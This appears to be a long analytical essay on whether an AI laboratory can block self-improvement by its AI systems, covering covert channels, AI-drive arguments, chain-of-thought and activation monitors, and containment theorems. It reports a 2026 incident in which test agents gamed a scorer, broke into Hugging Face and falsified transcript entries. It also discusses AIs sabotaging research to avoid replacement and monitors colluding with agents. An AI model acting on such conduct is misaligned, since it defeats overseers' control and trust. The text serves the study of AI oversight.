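Hopper and colleagues write that no program can determine exactly which usable covert channels every system contains, because the problem is undecidable. They add that cautious methods can find and remove all potential channels, including many that nobody could ever use, but that this often takes too many resources to be practical.

Something similar is true of most of the claims behind step 3.

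| Claim | Type of claim | What a defender can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No one can certify noninterference by watching one run | Impossibility | Compare runs, analyse the program or enforce a stricter rule |
| No efficient test can find well-hidden messages in varied traffic | Impossibility, if one-way functions exist and the sender can sample perfectly and share a key | Rewrite the traffic or restrict it to a few fixed forms |
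| No one can find exactly the usable channels in every system | Impossibility | Analyse finite models, or remove every potential channel |
| Removing every shared resource is impractical | Cost | Share in one direction, or only through a gateway |
| Large AI clusters are too complex to prove secure | Cost | Separate the machines and prove the gateway |

The impossibility results are about recognising hidden communication from the outside. They don't prevent a laboratory from cutting a communication path or limiting what it can carry. Yampolskiy's remark that hostile systems could hide data from their monitors is therefore plausible for instances that can send each other free text, but much less so for instances that can only report "passed" or "failed" at fixed times through a gateway.

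The laboratory could make step 3 very nearly false by leaving almost no room for hidden messages, but the restrictions would also leave little room for joint research. Its instances write code, explain results and build on each other's notes, all of which requires varied messages that are hard to standardise. A laboratory that mainly wanted to stop self-improvement might accept the restrictions, at least for the instances with access to training data or the next model's code. One that wanted AI to speed up its research would probably keep the free text, which would leave some capacity for hidden messages that no monitor would be guaranteed to detect.

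## Would AI systems try to get round a block on self-improvement?

Spare capacity for hidden messages is dangerous only if some AI instance would use it. The monitoring argument assumes that AI systems, or at least enough of them, would work against a block on self-improvement. The best-known arguments for and against this assumption date from before AI systems could do much research. Since July 2026 there has also been evidence of what large groups of agents do when people try to keep them apart.

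### Omohundro's case for a drive to self-improve

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the classic argument that AI systems would try to get round a block on self-improvement. He claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted", and that one of these is a drive to improve themselves.

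Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, counts a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. His example is a chess-playing robot. Most actions have a limited effect, but if the robot finds a better way to search for moves, it will play better in every later game. Improving itself is therefore one of the most useful things it can do, even if nobody has asked it to.

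Omohundro argues that a chess-playing robot would try to get round a lock on its software if changing the software would help it win. He doesn't think a built-in aversion to self-modification would help either, since the robot could get another system to do what it would not do itself. He calls trying to stop such systems from improving "a hopeless task" and recommends making sure that self-improving systems behave well.

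The argument depends on how long a system expects to go on working. Suppose an instance could spend two hours making its tools 20 per cent faster. In an eight-hour run, it would do only 7.2 hours' worth of work in the remaining six hours, so it would get more done by leaving the tools alone. The change increases total output only if the run lasts more than 12 hours. An instance that cared about the work of all later instances would have a much longer horizon, but that is a further assumption about its goals.

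Omohundro also argues that if a modification subtly changed a system's goals, the system would behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. He therefore expects systems to study themselves closely before changing anything and to protect their goals. Others have taken this danger as a reason for systems not to self-improve at all.

### Why an AI might hold back

Salib accepts the usual case for AI risk, including that a capable system can have almost any goal and that nobody knows how to make it share ours. He then applies the case to an AI that could build a better one. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable system to collect steel. The steel collector finds steel in the hardware that its maker runs on and starts to take it apart. (Salib allows that words like "fear" may be metaphors here. His point is that a system able to plan towards a goal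 will act as if it had fears.)

Giving a successor the same goal can be hard. If an AI's goal is "clips that I make", a successor with a copy of that goal will want to make the clips itself, and the two will compete for wire. Even if the goal doesn't depend on which system makes the clips, training may give the successor a different goal that coincided with the intended one during training. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, and the AI learned to collect all of them. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, it still picked up every key before opening the last chest.

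How far this should deter a system depends on what it stands to gain. Suppose an improved version would achieve a fraction *g* more than the present one if it kept the same goal, and nothing that the present one values if it didn't. If *p* is the chance that the goal changes, improvement is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)(1 + *g*) > 1, or *p* < *g* / (1 + *g*).

For a gain of 10 per cent, self-improvement is worthwhile only if the chance of a changed goal is below 9 per cent. For a tenfold improvement (*g* = 9), that chance can be almost 90 per cent. Salib's reply is therefore weak for a system that expects an enormous gain. It is also weak if people are about to replace the system anyway, because holding back would preserve very little.

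### Which ability comes first?

In Salib's account, whether an AI would hold back from self-improvement depends on three capabilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and *alignment*, which here means making the improved system share the original system's goals. These capabilities could emerge in six different orders.

| Order of emergence | What the AI would do | Danger to people at first sight |
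|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, risk awareness, alignment | Improve for a while, then pause until it can align successors | Moderate |
| Self-improvement, alignment, risk awareness | Improve without a pause | High |
| Risk awareness, self-improvement, alignment | Wait until it can align successors | Low |
| Risk awareness, alignment, self-improvement | Wait until it can improve itself | Low |
| Alignment, risk awareness, self-improvement | Improve as soon as it can | High |
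| Alignment, self-improvement, risk awareness | Improve as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks AI systems will be able to recognise the risk of self-improvement first, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment, because easier abilities usually emerge before harder ones. To recognise the risk, a system has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve AI deliberately, it also has to know a great deal about machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because most ways of making a system more capable don't make it share its maker's goals. Among people, too, most can understand why a powerful machine might be dangerous, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment.

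He also responds to readers who think a more dangerous order is likely, with alignment coming before self-improvement. He argues that this would probably happen only if alignment were the easier problem. People can already improve AI, so if alignment is easier, they should soon be able to align it too.

Salib therefore predicts that when AI systems reach roughly human ability, progress will level off for a time, at least if the AIs get to decide.

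### Resisting together

One cautious AI could not stop the others from improving themselves. If each expected its rivals to improve, each might do the same in self-defence, as competing AI companies do now. Salib thinks AIs might avoid this race more easily than people. They might be able to show one another their code, exact copies could partly infer each other's plans, and only a few systems would be able to improve themselves at first.

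These systems might also obstruct human researchers, for example by spoiling their data or adding bugs to their code. A more capable AI could be a risk to them as well as to people, and they would have a further reason of their own to obstruct the work, since companies tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

AIs that secretly sabotaged self-improvement research would be evading human oversight as much as AIs that secretly pursued it, and they might coordinate through the same covert channels. A laboratory would still have to watch for them.

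The economist Joshua Gans had reached a related conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He imagines an economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI whose only goal is to make paper clips starts with no power. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it.

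If the paper-clip AI switched on a power-seeking AI, the power-seeking AI would become stronger, take all the paper-clip AI's resources and use them to gain more power. The number of paper clips would fall to zero. The paper-clip AI can make at least some clips if it leaves the other AI off, so it does. The paper-clip AI has the same problem controlling the AIs it creates as people have controlling it.

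In this model, however, the paper-clip AI can safely switch on research AIs, because they have no power to seize anything. Gans therefore gives a reason to expect that AIs would avoid building AIs with that power, but no reason to expect that they would avoid building better researchers, which is the kind of improvement at issue here. He also acknowledges that the problem returns if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals. VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, a plain-language version, makes the same concession for AIs that can solve the control problem with perfect confidence.

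### When people give the instruction

Omohundro, Salib and Gans all discuss AIs that decide for themselves whether to improve. In a laboratory, people usually make that decision and then assign the work. Salib recognises that people might improve AI by using narrow systems that have no awareness of their own situation. He calls this a serious danger, but it isn't self-improvement in his sense, and his argument doesn't cover it.

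Current systems fall somewhere in between. Claude, which led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, is a general-purpose model. According to Salib, even GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could explain why one AI might be a threat to another. So AI systems were aware of the risk before they could do much AI research, as he predicted, but they still do the research when people ask them to.

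A system that can explain a risk may not act on it. An instance whose only goal is to finish its current task loses nothing if next year's model has other goals. Training may reinforce this indifference, because rewarding completed research tends to remove any reluctance to do it. Salib could reply that his prediction concerns more capable systems with goals of their own. That may be right, but then a laboratory can't rely on the reluctance he describes to stop today's systems from improving themselves.

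A system that improves AI on instruction has no need to hide the work, but a problem arises when the task and the block conflict. Suppose staff ask an instance to raise a model's test score, and the laboratory forbids the most effective change. The instance might give up, or it might treat the rule as an obstacle, as Omohundro expects. In July 2026, many agents faced a similar conflict, though their task was not AI research.

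### The message board of July 2026

To test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards deliberately switched off. It meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and set up a message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, that gave them access to private data and code.

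Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, did the work at OpenAI's offices.

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to complete in the required way. The agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They wrongly believed that it would check how they had reached their answers, so they spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check that OpenAI wasn't using. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

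METR had an AI system examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
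| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. When the AI system picked one main motive for each agent, it classified about 60 per cent as trying to understand the scorer and about 30 per cent as seeking solutions or records.

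The closest motive to self-improvement is strengthening the group. In METR's paraphrase, one agent reasoned that general capabilities could be useful to its peers. Agents also shared tools that didn't help with their own tasks, and one agent near the end of its run passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. Some of this was self-modification by the definition used here, because the board was a shared memory that outlasted individual runs. METR believes the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. But METR found no sign in this period of a general way to fool the scorer.

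Some agents risked their own runs to get information for others. This doesn't fit well with Omohundro's picture, in which the chess robot protects itself to keep winning. It makes more sense if those agents thought they had already failed, as several did. One agent that still had a large budget reasoned that its own chances were perhaps close to zero, so it might as well sacrifice itself.

Training is another possible explanation. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI says it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some of this training happened while agents had access to an earlier message board, which was also unapproved. The behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found the tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's normal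 software and instructions.

Knowing that the attack was out of bounds rarely stopped an agent. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90 per cent joined in. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

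### How people noticed

OpenAI's staff had seen agents exchanging messages well before the attack. According to OpenAI, agents began leaving each other notes in May, and an internal team noticed around the 26th. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the flaw they had exploited and resumed testing on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had grasped the significance of the messages. By the next day, agents were communicating again.

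Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. A person saw the messages, but someone also had to recognise their importance and have the authority to stop the work.

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on the 13th. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that they were inside for about two and a half days. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents breaking into its own systems. It connected the two incidents the next day and began to contain the agents.

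Detection is enough when people can respond before the damage becomes irreversible. OpenAI responded nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. By then, agents had copied private data out of Hugging Face, and nobody could reverse that.

### What the investigators could not establish

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at material from 7 July onwards. OpenAI set the limits of the review, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out, so METR did not examine the origins of the behaviour in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

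The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, one person reading full-time would need almost 70 years to read them all. The investigators relied on AI agents for most of the analysis and later found several errors. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

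The transcripts were not fully reliable either. About 7 per cent contained entries that agents had falsified, though every case METR found was a small and obvious test. This makes one of the most reassuring findings harder to interpret, because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's search of these transcripts. The search found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but very rarely about hiding from people.

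### Hidden or merely unwatched?

The message board was a covert channel in the broad sense, because it connected agents that OpenAI intended to keep apart, through a service that nobody had meant for messages. One agent called it a "covert mailbox". In Lampson's narrower terms, it was a storage channel.

However, the messages were in abbreviated but readable English, so this was not steganography. Most agents signed with a consistent name, and METR could trace almost all of the messages to the agents that wrote them. Near the end, after a case of mistaken identity, some agents began using cryptographic signatures, which proved who had written a message but did not hide its contents.

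The incident is a clear example of step 3 if the step means only that agents can communicate while nobody is paying attention. A laboratory can correct that failure by reading the messages or closing the path. The incident doesn't support the stronger claim that agents can communicate without leaving anything for an attentive watcher to find, because anyone who had read the board on 11 July would have seen hundreds of agents discussing an attack.

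Investigators found no hidden messages, but this is weak evidence that the agents couldn't send them. Investigators would be unlikely to find well-hidden messages, and the agents had little need to hide anything while nobody challenged their open ones. The agents might behave differently under closer monitoring.

The incident does show how quickly instances can develop shared habits. New agents often understood very terse messages at once, which METR suggests may be because they were running on the same or similar models. Two agents set up personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other, apparently without either copying the idea. All of this happened in the open, so it doesn't establish that agents could agree on a secret code, but it suggests that a lack of common conventions is a weaker obstacle than it might have seemed.

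### Is there any sign of a drive to self-improve?

The July agents were trying to pass a test. No one has shown that they sought greater ability for its own sake or tried to build a more capable successor against their developers' wishes. The incident therefore doesn't confirm Omohundro's claim that almost any goal leads to self-improvement, although the agents did treat barriers as problems to solve.

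But the monitoring argument does not require a general drive to self-improve. An agent need only treat a block as an obstacle to its assigned work, as many agents did in July. An agent assigned to AI research might get round a rule against self-modification for the same reason. How often this would happen is unknown, but the hundredfold difference between settings suggests that developers have considerable influence over it.

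Researchers could test more directly for a drive to self-improve. They could give agents an AI-research task that can be completed by permitted means, make a forbidden method of self-improvement available, and count how many agents use it. The July incident doesn't show whether agents have such a drive, because many of the agents involved had no permitted way to succeed.

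## Can AI systems do the watching?

The agents on the July message board wrote in readable English, so the main thing missing was an attentive reader. An AI system could do that job. A monitor with 100 billion weights performs roughly two operations per weight for each token it reads, so it would need about 30 chips to read everything written by 1,200 instances that each produce 50 tokens a second. Reading the same text would take nearly 48,000 people. A monitor that reasons at length about what it reads would need several times as many chips, but a laboratory could still afford them.

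In its report on the July incident, OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that this monitoring wasn't running in July, so it didn't fail. But OpenAI made its estimate with hindsight, and its staff had already let the test continue after an earlier alert.

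According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents inside AI companies. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement. A separate model reviews records of agents' actions and flags anything suspicious, and people then decide what to do.

### Actions and reasons

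A monitor can look at an instance's actions, its written reasoning or its internal activity. If instances can act only through a gateway that records everything, they can't leave an action out of the record. But an action may look innocent to a monitor that doesn't know why the instance took it. An instance that deletes 2,000 documents from a training set might be removing duplicates or removing every document that teaches caution.

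An AI system's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, can reveal the purpose of its actions. Monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*.

Accuracy is a poor way to compare monitors. If 10 actions in a million are harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.999 per cent of the time. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that multiplies the share of bad cases flagged by the share of harmless cases not flagged. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. One that flags 90 per cent of bad cases and 1 per cent of harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. The paper reports that models were generally easier to monitor when they wrote longer reasoning.

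The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains why a model's written reasoning should reveal anything. Nearly all advanced language models are *transformers*, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. To use a result from a late layer in an early one, the model has to write a token and read it back. A long enough chain of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through the text. Similarly, most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers without writing down the working.

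On easier tasks, a model can work without writing down its reasoning, so a monitor depends on the model's habit of doing so. The model might lose that habit in training or override it. Even on hard tasks, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, and the incriminating part might not. Designing a new training method in secret would probably take a lot of written reasoning, but adding a line to a memory file might take none.

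The position paper lists several ways developers could make a model's reasoning less informative. They could train more heavily on results alone, which doesn't reward readable English. They could reward reasoning for looking good, either directly or as a side effect of rewarding good-looking answers. They could adopt designs that let a model reason at length without writing its reasoning down.

OpenAI accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during training. It concluded that this had probably not substantially affected how well the models could be monitored. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

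### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

Most of the measurements from 2026 suggest that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. In March, OpenAI still found it generally easy to monitor. By September, the company's tests showed that the reasoning of a new model, GPT-6 Astra, revealed less about the model's misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning had about theirs, according to the OpenAI safety document quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

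OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning looks like. Models that predicted text better after the first stage of training were better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some design changes also improved this ability. Training with rewards, or on text written by other models, could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The two measures are imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

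The link with text prediction is particularly awkward because the purpose of that first stage is to make the model better at predicting text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

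Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that is informative about its answer. The model answers the same question several times, with separate reasoning each time. Apart from an adjustment for the answer's length, the reward for each piece of reasoning is

log₂ (probability of its answer given this reasoning / average probability of that answer given each piece of reasoning).

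If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.4 on average, the reward is 1 bit. Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer gets no reward. The method also penalises the model for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from inventing a private code. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one.

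The researchers tried this on models whose earlier training had made them hard to monitor. One was a small coding model that often cheated on tests and concealed it. The monitor flagged only 1.4 per cent of the cheating before the new training and 37.4 per cent after it, while false alarms rose from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Rewarding longer reasoning alone raised the share flagged to only 3.9 per cent. The new training also reduced the model's cheating from 86 to 27 per cent of cases. Another model worked in customer support and often denied that products had defects. The monitor caught 39.5 per cent of those denials before the training and 93.1 per cent after it.

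The coding monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. Anwar and colleagues say that further work must establish how well the gains survive more training or deliberate evasion. In general, they write, such monitoring fails when the reasoning lacks the relevant information, when nobody can follow the reasoning, or when the monitor misjudges information that is clearly stated.

### Reading the activations

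A monitor can also look for reasoning that a model never writes down. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small program trained on examples to recognise one pattern in these numbers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a good score. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. Probes take little compute to run, but each one detects only what its makers trained it to detect.

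*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a broader tool that translates activations into text. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The two copies train together and are rewarded for accurate reconstruction, which gets worse if the description leaves out too much. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. However, nothing in the training directly requires the descriptions to be readable or true.

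These tools could help with hidden messages too. The theorem that no efficient warden can find well-hidden messages applies to a warden who sees only the letters. An AI laboratory can also examine the computation that produced each letter, which might contain traces of the hidden message. The theorem doesn't rule out finding messages this way, but that doesn't mean anyone can recognise the traces.

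In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, reported that translating activations into text was proving practical. Lindsey writes that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic already runs in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

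The July incident might have been a good test of such tools, but Henry found no sign in OpenAI's or METR's report that anyone had examined the agents' activations. METR couldn't run the main model involved. Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act in complex settings and reason at length.

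### A million actions a day

Even a good monitor can overwhelm the people who check its alarms. Suppose a laboratory's AI instances take a million actions a day, and the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Checking the roughly 10,000 false alarms at five minutes each would take about 833 hours a day, which would require about 104 reviewers working eight hours each.

Suppose also that ten of the million actions are harmful and the monitor catches nine. Then only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. Someone who checks 96 alarms a day will get a real one about once every 12 working days, and people are more likely to miss rare signals.

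Sampling and filtering both reduce the work. The table assumes a second filter that discards 95 per cent of false alarms and keeps 90 per cent of real ones. It also assumes that different monitors make unrelated mistakes.

| Arrangement | False alarms people check per day | Reviewers | Harmful actions people check, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check every alarm | 10,000 | 104 | 9 |
| People check a random tenth of alarms | 1,000 | 10 | 0.9 |
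| A second filter checks the alarms first | 500 | 5 | 8.1 |
| Two monitors, either of which can raise an alarm | 19,900 | 207 | 9.9 |
| Two monitors, then the filter | 995 | 10 | 8.9 |

Random sampling saves labour, but it discards real alarms at the same rate as false ones. As with sampling the logs, a long project is easier to catch. If all ten harmful actions belong to the same project, there is about a 61 per cent chance that a person checks at least one of them. The second filter saves more labour and loses far fewer real alarms, but it can't recover anything the first monitor missed. Adding a second monitor catches most of what the first one missed, but doubles the number of false alarms.

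Companies already use layers like these. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which activation probes run first, then a model reviews activity, an agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and people respond at the end.

A false alarm rate of 1 per cent is realistic for at least one current monitor. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude judge each of its own conversations for signs that the user was seeking something harmful. At that rate, Claude flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, which may be wrong. They also concern misuse by people, so they don't measure how well Claude would report an instance that tried to modify itself.

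### Monitors with the same blind spots

According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A monitor may then miss the same things as the system it watches. Suppose two monitors each miss one harmful action in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one harmful action in 100 gets past both, but if the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, one in 20 does.

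A laboratory can reduce the overlap in what two monitors miss by having one read actions and the other read activations, or by using another company's model as one of them. It can measure the overlap by planting known violations and counting how many get past both.

Models from different companies can agree and still be wrong. After training a model, Anwar and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate how much the training had improved its reasoning. The three judges' average ratings were 0.18, 0.19 and 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 4. This agreement is reassuring if the judges make different mistakes, but models that learned from much of the same text could be wrong in the same way.

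A monitor can still be useful when it runs on the same model as the system it watches. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude's assessments of its own conversations have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

### Monitors that cooperate with the agents

A monitor might also recognise a violation and choose not to report it. Most agents on the July message board joined the attack, apparently without trying to alert a human. A monitor running on the same model might join in.

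But a monitor doesn't need as much freedom as the agents, because its task is different. It can receive a record and return a score without access to shared files or any other way to reply to the instances it watches. It could then help them mainly by failing to raise an alarm. The laboratory can test for that by planting violations and replace a monitor that ignores them.

Such tests work only if the monitor can't tell them from real cases. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a model may suspect a test without saying so. Having several monitors check one another helps, because a monitor that stays silent stands out when the others raise an alarm. This fails if they all cooperate with the agents.

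### Who monitors the monitors?

The chain of monitors watching other monitors doesn't have to go on forever, because in practice each layer has less to review than the one before. In the example, the monitor reviews a million actions, the filter reviews about 10,000 alarms and people review about 500. The monitor itself consists of a few files and settings, and ordinary software can check whether they have changed.

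It is harder to find out what the monitor misses, because missed cases don't reach the people who check alarms. If a day's million unflagged actions include one harmful one, reading 1,000 of them at random has only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. Testing the monitor with planted violations is far more efficient. If it catches about 300 in a row, the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of violations of that kind, because a monitor that missed 1 per cent would catch 300 in a row only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This result doesn't apply to kinds of violation that the testers didn't think of.

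*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares AI agents with human agents, such as employees or brokers. Anyone who delegates work knows less about it than the agent does. Kolt argues that monitoring may not make up for this if agents work at superhuman speed and nobody can interpret their decisions. AI monitors can match the speed, but they are agents too, and their decisions may be just as hard to interpret.

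Outsiders can check some of what a company says about its monitors. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test whether the monitors cover all internal use, would detect a rogue agent and deserve trust. Apollo Research, the AI-safety organisation where Hobbhahn works, has announced a pilot with OpenAI. Anthropic also plans to admit outside evaluators, and has proposed publishing measurements of how well people can oversee its agents.

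METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's July investigators had no such access to the main model.

### Which barriers are left?

Some of Yampolskiy's arguments that monitoring must fail apply only to human monitors, who read and react slowly and can't follow very complex systems. AI monitors remove the speed problem and may reduce the complexity problem. His other arguments apply to any monitor. No monitor can reliably foresee an ability that has not yet appeared, or find a backdoor that no efficient test can find. A system may also behave well until it no longer has a reason to.

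AI monitors can still help in these cases by noticing problems sooner. A backdoor that nobody could find by inspection may become visible in the model's behaviour once someone uses it. An AI monitor could reduce the time to detect a change from days to seconds, but if a person must approve every response, approval may still take hours. The laboratory could let the monitor stop actions by itself, but in the example it would then interrupt about 10,000 harmless actions a day.

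### Does AI review need a proof?

Comprehension audits, which test what staff themselves understand, reflect a less optimistic view of AI review. On a strict version of this view, AI review can't replace human understanding until someone proves the review is adequate.

No such proof is available for monitors that read reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers what it would take to build a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Models would have to keep writing reasoning that monitors can understand, or another model would have to translate it. Developers would also have to show that a model can't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. The roadmap concludes that robust safety cases of this kind require significant advances. The measurements from 2026 suggest that the first condition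 is getting harder to meet.

Comparing AI and human reviewers on the same planted cases would be fairer than demanding a mathematical proof that AI monitors are adequate, since nobody has proved that human reviewers are adequate either. Good results could justify relying on AI monitors for routine work, where mistakes are reversible and testers know roughly what violations look like. They would be much weaker support for letting AI monitors approve a new training method, because it might have a serious flaw of a kind that nobody had thought to plant.

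## Can a change be proved safe before it is made?

A mathematical proof about a program covers every possible input, including those nobody thought to plant as test cases. A laboratory could refuse every change that doesn't come with a proof of safety, instead of watching its instances for forbidden changes. The well-known theorems that seem to rule this out apply only to something more ambitious.

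### Rice's theorem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever. If such a solution existed, someone could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own text and then does the opposite of what the first predicts.

Rice's theorem extends this result to other kinds of behaviour. Suppose a checker correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe, where an unsafe program outputs a forbidden command on some input. The checker could also be used to solve the halting problem, as follows.

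1. Take any program *A* and any input *w*.
2. Write a program *B* that runs *A* on *w* without showing the result, and then outputs the forbidden command.
3. If *A* finishes on *w*, *B* goes on to output the command, so *B* is unsafe. If *A* runs forever, *B* never outputs anything, so *B* is safe.
4. The checker's verdict on *B* therefore reveals whether *A* finishes on *w*.

No program can determine that in every case, so the checker can't exist. Similar reasoning rules out a checker for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

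### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction but replaces the forbidden command with a procedure that harms people. It concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will cause harm. The paper assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, so deciding whether the superintelligence is safe would require answering that question for every program.

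The definition of containment matters as much as this assumption. A machine is containable only if some strategy stops it when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. A machine switched off in a vault harms nobody, but it isn't "contained" in this sense, because it can't take harmless actions either. The theorem doesn't show whether people can prevent harm by giving up some of the machine's benefits.

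Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions may exist, with an error rate that is very small but never zero. But a checker can err in two ways, by letting a harmful program run or by stopping a harmless one, and the theorem doesn't rule out a checker that makes only the second kind of error.

The standard reply is that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, gives this reply in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) and adds that people could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This is harder for agents in an AI laboratory, which write and run new programs all day. But each new program is a particular one, so the laboratory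 can require a proof before running it.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita extends the reasoning to self-modification, which the paper represents as a fixed, computable rule that always turns a program into a next version. The new version's behavior may depend only on the old version's behavior, not on its code. The safety property stays the same throughout, and the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The paper also assumes that a program that never answers is unsafe and remains unsafe after the change.

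Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

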